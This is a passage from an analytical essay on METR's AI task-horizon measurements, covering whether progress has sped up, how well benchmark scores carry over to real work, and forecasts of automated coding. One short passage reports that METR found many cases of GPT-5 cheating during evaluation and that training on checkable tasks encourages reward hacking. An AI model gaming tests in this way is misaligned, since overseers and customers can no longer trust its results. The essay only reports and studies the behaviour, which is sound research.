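The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the cause of the speedup, not its size. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 doubling of pace on Epoch's index to OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the 2024 doubling, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as they originally did, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

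This account explains why Epoch's index shows no second acceleration for the industry even though Anthropic sped up, since a company that is catching up can improve faster without changing the pace at the frontier. It also predicts a one-time change, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, better models should keep raising the pace. METR partly accepts this account, because it thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI only as of October 2026.

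The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. METR says the withheld evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But this reply can't persuade a critic who doesn't already trust METR. Ord and nostalgebraist can test their explanations only against the published scores, and METR isn't free to show any evidence it may have that would refute them.

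### Why the time-horizon chart caught on

Witkin thinks METR's chart succeeded because it lent "a sheen of rigor" to a story that many people already believed. Marcus and Davis say something similar about the people who made it go viral. They are probably partly right, since both sides pick the METR results that suit them. But a wish to confirm existing beliefs doesn't explain the result. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the group had not expected such a clear trend or such a straight line. That wish also doesn't explain why Greenblatt accepted the Anthropic assessment even though it contradicted his forecast.

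The chart's makers and its keenest users also belong to the same community. METR's office is one floor below the AI Futures Project's, in a building they share with other AI safety groups, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland in her essay for their comments. Such ties can make people too ready to trust one another's work, and can influence what METR decides to study. Cotra told The Indian Express that METR picks the questions whose answers would be most valuable for the world to know about AI and its risks, "and then the answers are what they are". A group that worried more about unemployment or the quality of public services would have chosen different tasks. Still, these ties explain the chart's early adoption by forecasters much better than its following on Wall Street or the compliments from Marcus and Davis.

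Rival camps may also accept the chart because it leaves much of the interpretation to readers. An optimist can see an approaching boom in it, and a pessimist can see a shrinking amount of time to solve alignment, without disputing the data. The reaction to the Anthropic assessment supports this explanation. METR published a rising line there too, and Ord, dprkay and nostalgebraist all worked from it without challenging the scores. They objected to METR's claims that the pace had doubled and that AI had caused most of the speedup.

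## Whether test results carry over to real work

People who accept METR's data disagree first about carry-over, or how well success on test tasks predicts success in ordinary work. With perfect carry-over, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about half of an engineer's week-long projects. Ramez Naam reaches a far lower estimate from figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI agents. His estimate implies that agents there succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about ten minutes.

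### What the tests leave out

METR itself listed many of the differences between its tasks and real jobs, and Witkin quotes that list in his criticism of the chart. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much they depend on sensible judgment. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource sparingly, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test loses one attempt, but deleting a company's customer records could be irreversible.

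The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that last months require people to work together, as Kwa points out in his January note for METR. None of METR's tasks had the agent go back and forth with a person, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could carry out a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. Lee adds that people at work sometimes have to figure out what the task is. Marcus objects to looking only at jobs of a day or two, because a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

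METR tried to estimate how much such differences matter by rating the longer tasks in its 2025 paper on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the agent could make an irreversible mistake or whether the environment changed while it worked. No task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier ones. This suggests that the gap between tests and jobs stays about the same size, though all the tasks were fairly tidy.

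Training may widen the gap between test results and real work. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also train on anything METR can grade automatically. Kwa argues that METR's gradable tasks will overstate real-world ability at least somewhat unless they are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

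Training of this kind can also encourage reward hacking. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR looks for cheating, but an ordinary customer may not notice it.

### Horizons outside METR's tasks

METR also applied its method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where an agent navigates a screen by looking at it, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes, while the same model's horizon on METR's software tasks was two hours or more.

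A 40- to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both fields improve at the same rate, computer use is three to four years behind software at seven months per doubling, or about two years behind at four months. Most of the fields METR examined improved at broadly similar rates, with horizons doubling every two to six months, but Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. A short horizon in one field can therefore mean only a delay, but the delay can grow if that field improves more slowly, as self-driving did.

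Even among programming jobs, length may not predict difficulty for AI. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark from real freelance jobs and recorded what each one paid. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Perhaps clients pay for urgency as much as for labour, in which case the result doesn't undermine METR's method. If price does track hours, though, the link between human time and AI failure is much weaker in freelance work than in METR's suite, and a horizon measured on one set of jobs poorly predicts performance on the other.

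### Trials with experienced programmers

METR's 2025 trial tested whether AI made developers faster at their own work. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

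The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

An agent that often succeeds can still slow people down. Suppose a programmer can do a task by hand in an hour, and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If the programmer spends 15 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task by hand when the agent fails, the task takes 45 minutes on average. If instructing and checking take 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes. Kwa writes that estimating research speed from a horizon requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. A doubled horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI automates, since the agent may fail half as often but in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

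The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR started a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably greater. Many developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial tended to exclude the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

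Randomized trials are getting harder to run, so researchers have turned to weaker evidence. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about twofold from its own research and about fourfold from Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, but advised great caution about both. Developers in the 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI made them faster.

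### Code that passes the tests

Code can pass its tests and still be too badly written to accept. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 changes written by AI agents for three open-source projects. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests.

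METR had adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their code in response to comments, as human contributors normally can. The study therefore shows that automated scores overstate how much finished code agents produce, but not that the agents were unable to write acceptable code.

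The work METR reported in July 2026 came closer to frontier research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR started from a record of 85.56 seconds, which people had already worked the training time down to, so an agent had to find something that many skilled people had missed.

METR compared agents and people by cost. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to be better value than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because they soon stop finding improvements.

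GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains came from lucky runs and disappeared when METR reran their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,000, or about 20 hours of human labour at METR's rate. Even for the best models, METR thought only about 70% of contributions met the maintainer's standards for merging. METR called the overall improvements modest and its estimates of human cost highly uncertain. Still, the models had gone from making no measurable contribution to making a small one on a problem that experts had already worked on intensively.

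### Tasks that require judgment

Checking whether a training program runs faster is easier than judging whether a research question is worthwhile. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks whose results are harder to check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

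The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings could be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being one its staff would use. The ratings suggest that models' judgment is improving too, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that the models did poorly. Readers also have to trust METR more on these results than on a bug fix, because the results depend on its staff's opinion of whether an evaluation is useful.

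OpenAI's researchers describe their own work similarly. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays the company's finding that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who work on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who work on the initial training said they had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Researchers thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

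### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI measures how well agents do the work its researchers give them. It said in September that it uses an AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded, and that it groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and its chart of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The tasks are real work, but their outcomes and the human times are both estimates. METR instead times people doing many of its tasks.

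In November, OpenAI reported that by October agents were completing, on their own, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs, 29% at building environments to train and test models, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. This last kind of work is software engineering, the field METR tests, so a difference in field does not fully explain the gap between test results and real work.

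The agents are useful despite their low reliability. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

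Naam compared these internal results with the horizons METR's chart would suggest. He took Google's figure from the model card, or technical description, for Gemini 4 Argon. He calculated the expected horizons by converting the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style horizons. The table shows how many times longer the expected 80% horizons are than the internal ones.

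| Expected 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, converted from the ECI | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Best models on 1 September 2026, converted from the ECI (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's published success rates, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, allow a rough check. A curve of METR's type that passes through those rates at the middle of each range reaches 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes.

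Naam's figure for OpenAI is therefore plausible, but he makes the contrast starker by using 80% rather than 50%. Press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. If so, that is roughly 18 times the internal 50% figure.

### How much of the gap is real

Critics have told Naam that the ECI predicts time horizons poorly. Their criticism has some merit for his largest ratios. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, or about three to four working weeks. But the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about one week.

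The smaller ratios are more robust. By the same rule of thumb, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This calculation doesn't use the ECI. A conversion error could explain the whole 33-fold gap only if it amounted to five doublings, or about 25 points on the index, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any model the public has seen. But those scores come from well-specified tests, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't compare the two companies on everyday work. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models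 do so much worse at OpenAI than their benchmark scores imply.

The objection that staff give agents impossible tasks is more serious. METR checks its tasks and repairs faulty ones, but a researcher may ask for something that nobody could do with the available data or permissions. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. An agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve with a typical slope (b = 0.6), its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its original length, while its 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, even an agent that completes every possible one can't reach 80%, so it has no 80% horizon. Nobody has published the real share of impossible requests, but a modest share would account for much of Naam's result.

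The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to the code, and on its own projects newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers, who know the code. If so, a job that OpenAI lists as ten minutes could count as 50 minutes to three hours on METR's scale. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to a gap of about two to seven times. Together with a few impossible requests, it could remove most of the conflict between the two measurements.

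None of this makes the agents more useful to OpenAI. If its researchers can do a task in ten minutes that takes a newcomer two hours, an agent that does the task for them saves them only ten minutes.

### A constant gap or a growing one

The size of the gap matters less for forecasts than whether it is growing. If horizons on real work stay 33 times shorter than on tests, both double at the same rate, and real work lags by five doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. But if test horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every 7.2, the gap doubles every 7.2 months, and METR's doubling time does not apply to real work.

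Several of the likely causes produce a constant gap between test results and real work. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error in human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time. A fixed share of impossible requests also shortens every horizon by about the same factor. Training on checkable tasks, however, could widen the gap over time, because each round could improve test scores more than performance on ordinary work.

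Naam thinks the gap is growing fast. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a comparison over a slightly longer period. The last two rows of the table come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two published rates for each month.

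| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents at OpenAI improved somewhat more slowly than METR's latest reported pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Over the seven months, the gap would have widened by about half. At 80%, they hardly seem to have improved, which agrees with Naam. But that estimate extrapolates from tasks of two hours or more to tasks of a few minutes, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the results. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the doubling time at 80% would be about 8 months instead of 19.

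The tasks also changed. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, and its September report found that they were delegating longer, higher-level work. The success rates understate how much the agents improved if staff also gave them harder jobs of the same length, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid the jobs that agents do badly.

Other evidence for a growing gap is weak. In the study of open-source maintainers, the share of AI-written changes that maintainers would accept rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed automated tests, but METR considered this difference only suggestive. METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks is evidence against a growing gap, though it only covers models up to early 2025.

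The data support a large gap and suggest it is growing slowly. They don't establish the rapid divergence Naam describes. His claim depends on a few months of data and on success rates for short tasks. OpenAI could test it by saving a sample of its researchers' past requests, removing the impossible ones, and having each new model attempt the rest.

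## How forecasters extend the trend into the future

Two forecasters can accept METR's data and agree on how well the data apply to real work, yet predict dates for the automation of programming that are decades apart. In his January note for METR, Kwa points out that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move that date between 2028 and 2050. The parameter describes how the curve will bend in future, and past data provide little evidence about that.

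### Four inputs to a date

To get a date from METR's chart, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time, a target horizon at which something important is supposed to happen, and an assumption about whether the doubling time will change. If it stays constant, the calculation is short:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

The number of doublings between the starting horizon and the target is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. If an agent has a horizon of 16 hours (an illustrative figure) and the target is 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, the target is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. Reaching it would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from the 16-hour start.

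If the doubling time changes, the forecaster has to add up the time each doubling takes. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

| Target | Constant 7 months | Constant 4 months | 4 months, each doubling 10% longer | 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter |
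|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 24 months | 14 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 2,000 hours | 49 months | 28 months | 38 months | 21 months |
| Infinite | never | never | never | 40 months |

If the first doubling takes four months, the shape of the curve barely changes the forecast date for reaching a one-month task horizon, but it shifts the date for a one-year horizon by almost a year and a half.

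An error in the starting horizon usually matters less, since a starting horizon that is twice too high makes the forecast only one doubling time too early. But the choice between test tasks and real work changes both the starting horizon and the doubling time. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon at its release in September 2026 and horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours in spring 2027. OpenAI's figures for its researchers' own requests imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and a doubling time of five months. At that pace, horizons would not reach 167 hours until spring 2029, 31 months later.

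Naam writes that, according to influential forecasts, by 2027 AIs should be able to do tasks that take people years. At METR's latest pace, the task horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or about one working year, in about May 2028, so an earlier date requires a higher starting point or a curve that bends upwards.

### Which horizon matters

METR chose one month as its target for two reasons, which the AI Futures Project quotes in a 2025 post. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would also surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take roughly a month to learn the job and start being useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the background to a project as they do.

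The AI Futures Project was forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI at least as good as the best human programmers, and expected it to need a longer horizon. One of its experts estimated that it would need a horizon of about six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. That interval spans eight doublings, which would take 32 months at four months per doubling.

Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, had an interval that reached 1,200 years. He was allowing for the possibility that METR's tasks are so unlike real jobs that an AI would need a 1,200-year horizon on them to manage a few months of actual work. Even that horizon is only 17 doublings above 16 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year. Those doublings would take a little under six years at four months each and ten years at seven.

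A target in hours is also ambiguous, because tasks of the same length can be very different. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations of AIs completing easily checked software jobs that would take people months to years. These AIs had in a sense passed a one-month target, but they hadn't replaced programmers. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that a month-long task might consist of many straightforward steps or one difficult theorem. Forecasters who extend METR's line to a month assume an unspecified mixture of the two.

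The same post proposes replacing the fixed 50% standard with the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human baseliners. The baseliners also failed more often on longer tasks. The curve fitted to their results gives them a 22% success rate at 16 hours, and extending it gives about 3% at one month, so an AI would have to do much better than the baseliners to reach 50% on month-long tasks. By the proposed measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of 4.5 hours instead of 2.3, and horizons doubled every 1.9 months.

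This human-relative horizon becomes infinite once a model is more reliable than people at every task length. The post projected that this would happen in September 2026, or in April 2027 if properly motivated people could do 80% of 16-hour tasks. The earlier date depends on the baseliners performing poorly, and many of them gave up. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's results technically gave people a time horizon of about one hour, which probably reflects how long they were willing to spend on artificial tasks for limited pay.

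Some evidence already suggests that beating those baseliners is too low a target. According to an update to the post, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell with task length about as gradually as the baseliners' did. But almost a year later, OpenAI's agents failed about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

### Why doublings might get faster

The AI Futures Project argues for superexponential growth by comparing AI with people, whose ability doesn't seem to be limited by the length of a task. A good programmer, for example, can write long programs as well as short ones. People manage large projects by dividing them into smaller goals, remembering what they have done and learning what they need for the next stage. An AI that acquired these general skills could apply them to projects of any length. The project therefore expects an AI to need more new skills to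 get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. If AI gains new skills at a steady rate, later doublings of its task horizon will take less time.

Kwa accepts part of this argument. He reasons that an AI that could do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite, so growth must eventually become superexponential. But this doesn't establish when the change will happen, and horizons could double at a steady pace for another decade first.

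The 50% horizon also seems unlikely ever to become infinite. That would require an agent's success rate to stop falling as tasks get longer and harder, and even people's success rates fall. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes that an infinite horizon is plausible when AI is measured against people, but much less so when it is measured at a fixed 50% success rate. If that's right, an AI could outperform programmers on tasks of every length while its horizon on METR's chart remained finite, and the trend on the chart would not have to curve upwards before that happened.

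The flat stretch Fithian found in METR's data, between two and 30 minutes, doesn't support the argument either, because the AI Futures Project expects such a stretch at much greater lengths, where METR has few or no tasks.

Automating AI R&D could also speed up the doublings, even if each one is as hard as the last. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence that this has begun. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers still control the work, and METR sees only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

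The acceleration could stop if something else holds research back. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it had no confidence in that conclusion. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't assess the conclusion.

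### Why the pace might hold or slow

The usual argument for a plain exponential is that it has described the data since 2019 with few assumptions. People who expect a later acceleration also use the exponential. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many AI measurements. In their forecasting model, progress stays nearly exponential until AI is close to automating coding.

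The original exponential, however, has been a poor forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. At seven months per doubling, GPT-6 Astra, released 18 months later, should have had a horizon of about five hours, but press reports put it at about 40 hours. A four-month doubling would have given 20 hours. METR's new tasks may account for some of the difference, but an eightfold miss is hard to explain that way. Anyone who favours a plain exponential has to argue that the pace changed once, around 2024, and has been steady since.

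That change might have been temporary. In a 2025 paper, METR suggested that training models to act as agents could have given horizons a one-time boost, after which growth would slow, though it thought a lasting speed-up more likely. Reinforcement learning gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown. When it used only a small share of training compute, developers could scale it up much faster than their total compute. If it started at 1% of the total and grew tenfold a year while the total tripled, it would need more than the total by the fourth year. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total.

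Some forecasters expected this limit to return the doubling time to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, with no sign of that slowdown yet. A slowdown could appear first in work that METR's trend hardly covers, such as choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use for such work.

Money, chips and electrical power also limit total compute. A developer that spends $5 billion on training compute and triples its spending every year would need $405 billion four years later. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but nobody can triple spending for long. In its 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project assumed that growth in compute would slow in 2029. If AI hasn't automated coding by then, doing so could take much longer than forecasters would predict by extending the trend in a straight line.

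A slowdown wouldn't cancel earlier gains. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would double 6.9 times, compared with 3.4 times at the old seven-month pace. If the old pace then returned, horizons would stay 11 times as long as under the old trend, and permanently two years ahead of it.

### The *AI 2027* model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* asked forecasters to estimate the doubling time, the target horizon and the chance that growth would be superexponential. A program then drew many combinations of values from each forecaster's estimates and recorded the date each one implied for a superhuman coder. The median date was October 2027 with the estimates of Nikola Jurkovic of METR, December 2028 with Lifland's, and January 2032 with those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

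The blogger titotal published a long critique of this model in 2025. One of its main targets was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. titotal thought the authors had given too little justification for a formula that makes the horizon infinite within a few years almost regardless of present ability. With the illustrative numbers above, where the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at 16 hours or one minute. An AI that starts at one minute reaches 2,000 hours only a year later than one that starts at 16 hours, although its initial horizon is 960 times shorter.

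titotal also objected that the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment. Someone with that much freedom can draw several plausible curves through METR's few data points and get very different dates.

The authors accepted some of the technical criticism but defended the general approach, saying they had explained why they departed from METR's seven-month line: the recent trend was faster, later doublings might be easier, and AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. They had also given some weight to a plain exponential. Kokotajlo has said that the group had formed its views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published its chart. The forecast therefore didn't originally come from the curve, and a flaw in the curve doesn't refute the group's reasons for expecting fast progress.

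The model gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he wrote that the later date looked more accurate.

### The AI Futures model

The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

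The new model relates horizons to "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so a developer that learns to get the same result from half the computation has doubled its effective compute. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then projects when a company will have that much. Better AI speeds up the research that makes methods more efficient, which makes the projected date earlier.

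The parameter that Kwa singled out, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", is the ratio of the effective compute required for each doubling of the horizon to that required for the previous one. At 1, every doubling requires the same amount. At 0.9, each requires 10% less than the last, and above 1 each requires more. Kwa says there is little data on this, so the forecaster has to choose the value largely by argument.

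By August 2026 the authors preferred another starting point, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assume that the added speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the added speed must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

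Forecasts based on uplift have a clearer target than those based on horizons, but their starting value is harder to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial with programmers, as roughly a lower bound, while the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. With his other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 44 months if uplift starts at 1.04 and in 13 months if it starts at 4.

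The authors also extrapolate revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each author guesses how much revenue a company would have by the time it built an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors concede in the August update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

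The forecasters still adjusted the results by hand. Brendan Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The project's latest medians come from its November 2026 update, which thezvi quotes. All its authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. An AI that can take over AI research must presumably also be able to code, so these forecasts imply an automated coder by 2027 too. The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, not an extension of the horizon chart.

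All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The authors explicitly adopted that condition in August, after admitting that they had been unclear about it. If companies or governments agreed to the pause the authors recommend, a later arrival would not show the forecast was wrong.

### Why past data fit rival curves

METR's comparison clearly favoured an exponential curve over a hyperbolic one, which becomes infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared the same two curves on the 50% horizon and found almost equal support, with Akaike weights of 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbolic. Akaike weights divide the support between rival curves after a penalty for extra adjustable values.

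The post's author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, considering their results unreliable, and warned that the comparison was sensitive to such choices. Excluding those two models shortens the period over which the curves could diverge.

Such curves are hard to tell apart using data from recent models. A curve with a constant doubling time of 3.3 months rises from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours. A curve whose first doubling takes four months, with each later doubling 10% shorter than the one before, rises from the same starting point to 47 hours. Between those two models' release dates, the curves never differ by more than about a quarter, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Yet by the middle of 2028, the first curve reaches about 3,900 hours, or two working years, while the second has already reached infinity.

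If the bend began in early 2025, as in this example, about six more months of data might reveal it. The curves predict horizons of about 140 and 390 hours for March 2027, a gap slightly larger than METR's historical error of about a factor of two in each direction. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also suggests that six more months might help, though mainly for the human-relative measure.

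A bend in the trend that begins only now would take longer to detect. The next table starts again from an illustrative task horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Time from now | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 44 hours | 45 hours | 47 hours |
| 12 months | 108 hours | 128 hours | 167 hours |
| 18 months | 239 hours | 362 hours | 817 hours |
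| 24 months | 488 hours | 1,024 hours | 6,640 hours |

The accelerating curve is only 30% above the exponential after a year. It is more than double the exponential after about 18 months, and the slowing curve takes about two years to fall to half the exponential. By then the accelerating curve is 16 months from becoming infinite, so people waiting for the data to show which curve is right would have used up more than half of the available time.

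More data may not narrow the forecasts. The AI Futures Project expected a year of new results to reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but said the uncertainty could easily grow instead. If progress looked slower, more of the possible dates would fall in later years, when compute and the number of researchers are likely to grow more slowly, so the forecast would spread over a longer period.

METR would also have to measure horizons that long. To distinguish 140 hours from 390, it needs tasks that take a skilled person one to several months, with reliable estimates of how long each takes. In January 2026 Kwa wrote that METR lacked tasks of more than two hours for testing future models. Newsroom America reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with much longer estimated times. The measurements now depend partly on how accurate those estimates are.

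## What longer task horizons imply for safety, society and policy

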